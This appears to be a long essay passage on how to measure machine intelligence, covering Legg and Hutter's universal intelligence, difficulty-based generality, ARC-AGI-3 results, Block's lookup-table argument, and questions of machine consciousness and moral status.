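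Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", helped devise the most ambitious alternative to standards based on human tasks. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects experts' definitions of human intelligence, reduces them to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turns this into a formula for measuring the intelligence of any agent.

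An environment, in their sense, is anything that sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1 in each round and receives an action in return. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. But if each coin lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%, so an agent that notices the bias can double its winnings by guessing two.

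The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which Legg and Hutter limit to 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit in the shortest program for an environment halves its weight.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. The expected answer to a question that asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Only 10 counts as correct, because the rule behind it is simpler.

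Suppose there were only two environments, the coin game and chess, with programs of 3 and 10 bits. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024:

| Agent | Reward in coin game | Reward in chess | Plain average | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess specialist | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.013 |
| Quick learner | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.113 |

The specialist has the higher average, but the quick learner's universal intelligence is about eight times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation and usually repeats the best one, because that program can learn something in almost any environment.

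They then improve the basic program by making it look further ahead. In one environment, an agent at a playground slide gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing and a much larger reward for sliding down afterwards. A program that considers only the next reward will hardly ever climb, while one that considers the next two will. The formula scores how well an agent steers, which usually improves when the agent predicts better. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. It weighs every computable explanation of what it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

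Goldfeder and colleagues reject the definition as infeasible, because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. This is a poor objection, since the formula gives every agent a score, however low, and doesn't require success everywhere. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that all functions count equally, and the formula's weights are very unequal.

Legg and Hutter don't know how a person would score on universal intelligence. They expect people to do well in extremely simple environments, but suggest that some learning algorithms might outscore them overall, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. A test battery built from human tasks is unlikely to produce that result, so universal intelligence is independent of people in the way Goldfeder and colleagues want.

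Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. They suggest approximating it by generating programs at random, running the agent in the environment each one describes, and weighting the results by program length. Testers could also work through the programs from shortest to longest, but they would have to reset the agent each time to stop it learning the order.

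### Choosing the reference machine

A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure length on a "reference machine", an idealised computer with its own programming language. Suppose a different machine has chess built in as a 2-bit command, while the coin game takes 12 bits. The weights become 1/4 for chess and 1/4,096 for the coin game. Neither agent has changed, but the chess specialist now scores 0.250 and the quick learner 0.013, so the specialist's score is about 20 times higher.

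The choice of machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can run another's programs with the help of a translator. For many purposes, such as compressing a million-bit file, a difference of nine bits hardly matters. But in Legg and Hutter's formula the length is an exponent, so nine bits change an environment's weight by a factor of 512.

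Hibbard (2015) shows in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that, for any environment, one can choose a reference machine on which every agent's universal intelligence is almost exactly half its score in that environment. He first proved this in 2009. For example, suppose the one-bit program "0" runs chess and all other programs must begin with a string of twenty 1s. Chess then has a weight of 1/2 and everything else together has a weight of less than one in a million, so universal intelligence on this machine depends almost entirely on skill at chess.

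Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an agent following any computable policy, however foolish, can score close to the maximum for universal intelligence if the machine is chosen to suit it. The chosen machine gives a very high weight to an environment where an agent gets normal rewards as long as it follows that policy, and nothing ever again after its first departure from it. On the same measure, an AIXI built for an ordinary machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

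Their paper also gives some support to premise 1, because pure prediction doesn't have this problem. A predictor that starts with odd assumptions sees what happens after each guess, so a change of machine adds only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If it starts convinced that opening a certain door will ruin it, it may never open the door and never find out that it was wrong. This is another reason, besides the difficulty of choosing goals, why testers can score prediction more objectively than steering.

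The natural reply is to ban contrived machines, and Legg and Hutter suggest doing so by limiting the machine's complexity. They expect, but did not prove, that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers allowing only machines that a short program can simulate on some standard machine, but points out that someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

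The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that two sensible machines would rank a person and a mouse differently. But they do mean that the formula depends on human judgement. Somebody has to decide which machines are sensible, and people would probably choose ones that give reasonable rankings of the agents they already know.

### Success up to a given difficulty

In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a second approach, which is to arrange tasks by difficulty and record which ones an agent solves. They distinguish an agent's capability, roughly its total success across all levels of difficulty, from its generality, which is high if the agent fails only on tasks harder than those it solves.

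For example, take three agents and a large set of tasks spread evenly over difficulties from 0 to 10. The first agent solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder. The second solves half the tasks at every difficulty. The third solves only the tasks above 5. All three solve half the tasks, so their average scores can't distinguish them.

If C is the capability and D is the average difficulty of the tasks an agent solves, the spread of its successes is

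S = √[C × (2D − C)],

and its generality is 1/S. Capability is the area under the curve of success against difficulty, which is 5 for all three agents here.

| Agent | Average difficulty solved | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to 5 | 2.5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Solves half at every difficulty | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Solves only what is above 5 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

The first agent is the easiest to rely on, because anyone who knows a task's difficulty knows whether the agent will succeed. Unlike *g* or a percentile, the measure needs no comparison with a population, so testers can apply it to a single machine. In a test with series of letters, two programs built around arithmetic progressions solved some hard series but had lower generality than most of the 48 people, because they missed easier series that followed other patterns.

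Choosing a difficulty scale brings back human judgement. If testers rate tasks by how many people fail at them, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers in one's head is extremely hard and recognising a friend is trivial. A calculator would then look like the third agent, succeeding at hard tasks and failing at easy ones. If testers instead rate tasks by how much computation they need, as Moravec's paradox suggests, people would show that odd pattern. Even in a small experiment comparing 419 programs for classifying irises, Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues found that changing the measure of difficulty changed which program was the most general.

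*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that researchers should measure generality and stop talking about intelligence. It disputes two assumptions behind many benchmarks: that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that success on those tasks comes from a real inner quality. As evidence, it shows that models' scores on ARC's abstract puzzles don't track their ratings on LMArena, a benchmark of human preferences. But people may prefer an answer for its tone or clarity, so puzzle scores could measure something real without matching those preferences.

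Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its expected success on tasks drawn from some distribution. This is nearly the same as Majumdar's formula, without the budget, and has the advantage of requiring no assumptions about what goes on inside the model. The distribution is again the weak point. They say that testers need only a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of testing, but they don't say what the sample should represent.

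They also argue that testers should look at how success varies with difficulty, because a model that fails only on trivial tasks can have the same average as one that fails only on the hardest. They cite the 2021 measure for this but print a different formula, which measures how far an agent's successes lie from their own average difficulty. Of the three agents above, the one that solves only the easy half and the one that solves only the hard half both get a generality of 0.31, so the printed formula fails to separate them as intended, a fault the original formula doesn't have.

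They also conclude that testing on n tasks, with m questions on each, reduces the error in the estimate to about 1/√(mn). This is too optimistic. An earlier step in their proof includes an error term of about 1/√n from sampling only some of the possible tasks, and more questions on the same tasks can't reduce it. For example, 4 tasks with 10,000 questions each and 100 tasks with 400 questions each both total 40,000 questions. Their final formula gives an error of about 0.005 in both cases, but the error from sampling tasks is about 0.5 for the 4 tasks and 0.1 for the 100. These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The corrected result supports breadth more strongly than the one they state, because testers who want to know how a model will do on new tasks gain much more from adding tasks than from adding questions.

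Lexin Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replace the single scale of difficulty with 18, each for a different kind of demand, such as a type of reasoning or knowledge. They used these scales to analyse 63 tasks and 15 language models. On scales like these, a question about a colleague's mistaken belief might demand a lot of insight into other minds but no mathematics. A model's results show the level of each demand it can usually meet, which helps predict whether it will answer a new question correctly.

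A profile of abilities is more informative than one number. It also means a calculator need not seem strange, since its profile would be high on arithmetic and low on everything else. But people chose which demands to include and wrote the descriptions of the levels. If nobody thinks of the timing needed to catch a ball, a machine can have a complete profile that does not measure it.

### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI-3

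The standards so far mostly measure what an agent achieves. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, argued in 2019 that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues quote him as saying that the measurement should cover a range of tasks and allow for the system's priors (whatever it starts with), its experience and the difficulty of generalising. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10,000, the first has learned more efficiently, unless she already knew a very similar game.

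Chollet's definition doesn't mention people, but he thinks researchers should measure progress against human intelligence, even though he calls it general only "in a limited sense". His benchmark follows that advice. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says every version has aimed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI".

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions. *Schema* (2026) describes them as pictures on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, in 25 public games and 110 that are not generally available. A player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score depends on the number of actions a player needs on first meeting a game, including those spent exploring. If people's baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, its score for that level is

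(h/a)²,

up to a maximum of 115%. If the baseline is 40 actions, a machine that takes 50 scores 64% and one that takes 80 scores 25%. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains that the baseline is roughly the median of human players, and that later levels carry more weight.

People can solve every one of these games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. Someone who finished every level with 50% more actions than the baseline would score only 44%. A machine that scores 62.7% hasn't necessarily failed any levels. It could have finished them all with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or it could have matched the baseline on some levels and never finished the others. Telling these cases apart requires the results for each level.

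Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, put the best of the leading models at 0.50% around the time of the benchmark's release in March. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ because the two tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software that shows the model the game, passes on its moves and manages its record of earlier ones. The lower score comes from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. The higher one comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it while it works. A long game produces a lot of text, and the model has to work out the rules from its own past moves,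 so what the harness keeps can greatly affect how well it plays.

For comparing Astra with other models, 62.7% is the right figure, and the foundation treats it that way. The 99.9% is a score for the model and its software together. It is better evidence of what the model can do with suitable equipment, and ignoring it seems unfair, since people play with the memory they have. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reported a score of 16.53 in November 2026 for the hidden games in the benchmark's public competition. That score isn't comparable with either figure, because competition entries have nine hours and no network access, so they can't use a large model that runs elsewhere.

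Even a perfect score would leave part of Chollet's definition untested, because counting actions measures how much experience a machine needs within the game but not how much it had before. A model trained on thousands of similar games might need very few actions, like the chess player who already knew a similar game. Keeping most of the games unpublished prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on similar ones.

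The rule that games must be easy for humans also means the benchmark can't show whether a machine learns more kinds of thing than we do. The rule would exclude a game that machines would learn at once and people would find baffling, such as one with LeCun's scrambled pixels. The benchmark therefore tests for weaknesses that machines have and people don't, which is a sensible way to find out what machines still lack.

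### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as a standard. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. They regard this as close to Chollet's view, except that they don't call it general and don't want human intelligence as the benchmark.

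Putting learning first helps because no checklist can cover every skill a machine might need, and a system that learns quickly can pick up the skills the list leaves out. Yudkowsky and Soares's Beth, who studied the map, has the same advantage over Alice.

But speed of learning isn't a complete measure. Suppose one system masters a task in ten hours from a million examples, and another takes a hundred hours but needs only a thousand examples. Which one learns faster depends on whether speed is measured in time or in examples. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say which to use, or how skilled a system must become before it counts as having learned a task. A tester also can't time a system on every possible task, so somebody still has to choose a sample of tasks and decide how to combine the times, just as they would with the scores on a checklist.

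The word "useful" is meant to exclude an infinite number of pointless tasks, like the random functions in LeCun's count. Goldfeder and colleagues admit that they haven't defined it precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as possible criteria but leave the choice to others, because they think their argument doesn't depend on it. But the measurement does depend on that choice. A system that learns quickly to design proteins but slowly to comfort a patient would rank high if usefulness means market value, and perhaps much lower if patients decide what is useful.

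Goldfeder and colleagues extend the human standard more than they replace it, because their definition still requires a system to exceed people at any task people can do. Testers would need human baselines to check this.

### Comparing the standards

A good standard should be measurable, should still work for machines that are better than people, and should avoid arbitrary choices.

| Standard | Can testers measure it? | Does it reach beyond human ability? | Does it avoid arbitrary choices? |
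|---|---|---|---|
| Human range | Yes | No | No: which people and tasks |
| Universal intelligence | Only by rough approximation | Yes | No: the reference machine |
| Generality by difficulty | Yes, once they have a scale | Yes, with hard enough tasks | No: the scale and the tasks |
| Expected success (Dhar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, with suitable tasks | No: the distribution of tasks |
| Demand scales | Yes | Yes, with hard enough questions | No: which demands get a scale |
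| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Barely | No: the games and the players |
| SAI | Not yet | Yes | No: what is useful, and how to measure speed |

None of these standards avoids arbitrary choices, so the need to choose people and tasks isn't a special weakness of the human range. But some choices are easier for outsiders to check than others. If a tester recruits only graduates, critics can see this at once and repeat the test with other people. It is much harder to tell how the choice of reference machine will affect a ranking, and Legg and Hutter's formula had been in print for eight years when Leike and Hutter published their result.

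The human range does worst on the second test, because any machine that beats everyone at a task gets full marks, no matter by how much. ARC-AGI-3 has nearly the same limit, because a machine reaches the maximum for a level once it uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline. This matters little for tasks on which machines are still behind people, but machines have caught up on a growing number of tasks.

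On tasks where machines beat the best humans, testers can compare the machines with each other. Chess programs that all beat Carlsen can still earn different ratings by playing one another. Legg and Hutter describe a proposal by Hassan Masum and colleagues to extend this kind of rating to a broad range of tasks. It would work at any level of ability and wouldn't need human players. But Masum and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know which tasks to include or how much each should count.

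## What matching the human range would show about a mind

Even if a machine matched people by any of these standards, someone could still doubt that it thinks or feels anything, because the standards measure what it does. A tide table predicts high water without any intelligence, and perhaps a machine could pass every test in much the same way, by looking up the answers.

### Block's stored table

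The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine for conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks one of the conversations that begin with it and prints the second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine picks one of the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth. To keep the replies in character, the programmers might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

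The argument runs as follows:

1. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour, so the list is finite.
2. A machine with the complete list can reply sensibly to anything the judge might type.
3. The machine isn't intelligent. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply.
4. The capacity to behave sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

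Block extends the argument to bodily skills. If a robot's senses register the world in small fixed steps, as a digital camera does, it could receive only a finite number of sequences of sensory input in an hour. A big enough table could then list how the robot should run for every possible fly ball.

Premise 3 is the one to question. Block supports it with the case of Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once, white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves against the other, so he seems brilliant even though he doesn't understand the game. Block concludes that a performance is misleading evidence of intelligence to the extent that it echoes someone else's.

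Block's argument doesn't imply that every program merely reflects its programmers' intelligence. He accepts that a machine with general methods of learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own. His argument rules out one way of producing behaviour without requiring the human way. He thinks it would be chauvinist to call Martians unintelligent merely because their minds work differently from ours.

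*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the fault in his machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. But a fault in the replies themselves is hard to find. If the judge invents a word and uses it again half an hour later, the machine's list already contains conversations in which Aunt Bertha remembers what it means.

### Whether the table could exist

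Block considers the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. If there are 10¹⁵ sensible sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. He replies that his argument is about the concept of intelligence, so the machine only has to be logically possible. He also suggests saving space by using an 850-word version of English and storing shared openings only once. Even with these savings, if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each of 50 turns, there would be 10⁵⁰ different conversations, about as many as there are atoms in the Earth.

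The computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out how long a physically possible table could last. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, gives the length of conversation as

t = log₂(αr³)/β,

where αr³ is the number of bits that fit into a sphere of radius r, and β is the number of bits in a second of conversation. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, β is about 16.7, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. Shieber generously allows one bit for each Planck volume, a unit far smaller than an atom, and a radius of 6.9 billion light years. The table would last 37 seconds.

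Two of his inputs are wrong, but the errors barely change the result because it depends on a logarithm. He converts the Planck length incorrectly, which adds a quarter of a second, and the observable universe is nearly seven times as wide as his sphere, which would add another half-second. The speed of light matters more. It limits the size of the table, because a signal has to reach the right entry in time for the reply, and this reduces the figure to about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

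By the same formula, a language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has room for a lookup table of conversations lasting less than three seconds. A model that talks sensibly for an hour can't be looking up whole conversations, though it may well have memorised the answers to particular questions.

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, concedes that Block is logically right but argues that passing the test is still strong statistical evidence of a general capacity, given very weak assumptions about what is physically possible. For example, if a table covered 90% of the remarks a judge might make at each turn, the chance that it would cover every remark in a 50-turn conversation would be 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. Breadth strengthens the evidence because questions from many fields are harder to cover in advance. Novelty strengthens it even more, because a machine that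 solves a problem nobody has solved before can't have copied the answer from a list.

This evidence rules out memorisation, but Shieber doesn't claim that it proves intelligence. Block also imagines a computer that needs no enormous table because it calculates the movements of every particle in your body to work out what you would type. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. That is much less obvious than it is for the table, because the calculation would have to reproduce every step of your thinking to reach your answer.

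### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to decide what a test result shows about a mind unlike their own. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends a distinction that psychologists borrowed from linguistics, between what a system knows (competence) and what it does when someone tests it (performance). For instance, babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they expect things to fall and merely have poor control of their hands.

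Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees don't have the vocal tract to speak English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar.

Firestone applies the same reasoning to machines. An image-recognition program that had to choose from a fixed list of labels confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". When people had to choose from labels on that list, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict, which suggests its answer was less bizarre than it looks. By contrast, nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone treats this as a real difference because the people and the networks had the same two answers to choose from. The result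 is weak evidence about today's models, which are built differently.

Unequal conditions can distort tests of language too. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had not. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

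### Two opposite errors

People make two opposite errors about machines. They credit machines with human abilities they lack, and they miss real abilities because they don't look human. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, points out that researchers studying animal behaviour learned to guard against the first error before they took the second seriously.

Arithmetic on a clock face illustrates the second. Five hours after nine o'clock it is two o'clock, and most people work this out by adding 9 and 5 and subtracting 12. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small neural network had learned sums of this type by a different method, which amounts to adding angles. Nine hours is a turn of 270° and five hours is a turn of 150°. Together they make 420°, which is one full turn and 60° more, so the hand points to two. The network did this with sines and cosines:

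cos 420° = cos 270° × cos 150° − sin 270° × sin 150° = 0.5 = cos 60°.

Hardly anyone adds like this, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the network can't add. Millière and Rathkopf call that inference mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that what matters is whether the method works on new cases. A network that had only memorised a table of sums would fail on 9 + 5 if the table didn't include it, while the method of angles would still give the answer.

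ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, shows how easily people make the other error. It imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, which it ranked by importance. Block explains that "father" outranks "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The reply sounds attentive, but the same rule should also produce a question about the user's father when the user mentions Father Christmas. Weizenbaum's secretary nevertheless asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

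A comparison can also go wrong by scoring machines against an inflated picture of people, which Buckner calls "anthropofabulation." Critics complain that neural networks need far more examples than people do. AlphaGo played more than 100 million games against versions of itself, whereas Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. Buckner replies that human learning involves more examples than people usually assume. This narrows the gap, but it can hardly close one of 2,000 to 1 in games played.

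Millière and Rathkopf would still start from human abilities, so that researchers know what to look for in a machine. They object only to saying that a machine lacks an ability unless it does the task the way humans do. On this view, tests based on the human range are useful, but a machine that solves problems in unfamiliar ways may have abilities that nobody thought to test.

### Intelligence and consciousness

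A machine could be intelligent without being conscious, that is, without having any subjective experience. Gamez, who proposed measuring intelligence by prediction, thinks intelligence and consciousness need separate measures. People have both high intelligence and rich experience, but he doubts that one necessarily brings the other. Engineers can use very different materials and designs to build systems that score the same on objective tests of intelligence, and he thinks these systems are unlikely to have the same consciousness.

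Functionalists about consciousness would question that last step. David Chalmers uses a thought experiment to argue for a closer connection between how a mind functions and what it experiences. In it, surgeons replace your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. You go on behaving normally and saying that tomatoes look bright red. If chips couldn't support experience, yours would have to fade or suddenly vanish during the replacement, while you noticed nothing and reported no change. Chalmers finds this hard to believe and concludes that a brain made entirely of these chips would be conscious too.

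Even if Chalmers is right, his conclusion covers only a system that copies the brain's organisation in fine detail. Two systems with very different organisations can get the same test scores, so Gamez could accept that conclusion and still want separate measures.

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Such a broadcast would also help a person combine what she sees, remembers and wants when she faces an unfamiliar problem. If the theory is right, a machine's broad predictive abilities would be some evidence that it is conscious, provided they came from a similar broadcast.

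In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium, a large research group, tested global workspace theory against integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure and not to what it can do. Recordings of people's brain activity contradicted important predictions of both theories. That year the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and that we expect it in intelligent machines largely because consciousness and intelligence go together in humans. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues look in a machine's design for features that leading theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace. In 2023 they found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Under Seth's view, a machine could have every feature on their list and still not be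 conscious, and no accepted test can yet settle the disagreement.

Asking a language model whether it has feelings doesn't help much, because it learns to predict text in which people describe their feelings and would probably produce such descriptions even if it had none. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a psychological model in which people attribute thought and emotion to things through independent processes. If that is right, people may come to see a chatbot as having feelings without first deciding that it is intelligent.

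### Moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Smashing a car may wrong its owner, but not the car. A machine that scores high for breadth might seem closer to having this status, because people are the beings whose status we are surest of.

However, a newborn baby would have an AGI score near zero, and some people with severe cognitive disabilities would score far below GPT-5. It would still be seriously wrong to hurt them, so moral status doesn't require a wide range of abilities. Having those abilities doesn't guarantee moral status either, because Block's robot, if it could exist, would do everything a person can do, yet it is hard to see whom we would harm by switching it off. Some philosophers say that babies matter because of what they will become, or that all human beings matter because of the kind of being they are, but neither explanation makes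 a machine's test scores relevant.

Many philosophers still think that particular mental capacities matter morally. Peter Singer thinks the capacity to suffer is enough to make a being's interests count, and that equal interests count equally, regardless of the being's intelligence. But he thinks killing is usually worse when the victim is aware of itself as existing over time and has plans that death would prevent it from carrying out. Kant's followers give special importance to the capacity to act for reasons. Eva Kittay, a philosopher whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, rejects rankings based on such capacities and emphasises people's relationships with one another.

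In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues describe two ways an AI system might come to matter morally, by being conscious or by being an agent that sets and pursues its own goals in a sufficiently rich sense. Such agency is closer to steering than to prediction, and a system could have it in a narrow field. They don't claim that any current system qualifies, but they think the chance is high enough for companies to prepare. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models matter morally.

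Prediction can still affect how much a being suffers, if it can suffer at all. Singer points out that a person who knows what is going to happen to her may dread it for weeks, while an animal in the same position would not. But he adds that a wild animal can't tell an attempt to catch and hold it from an attempt to kill it, so it may be terrified, whereas a person could be told that she will soon be free.
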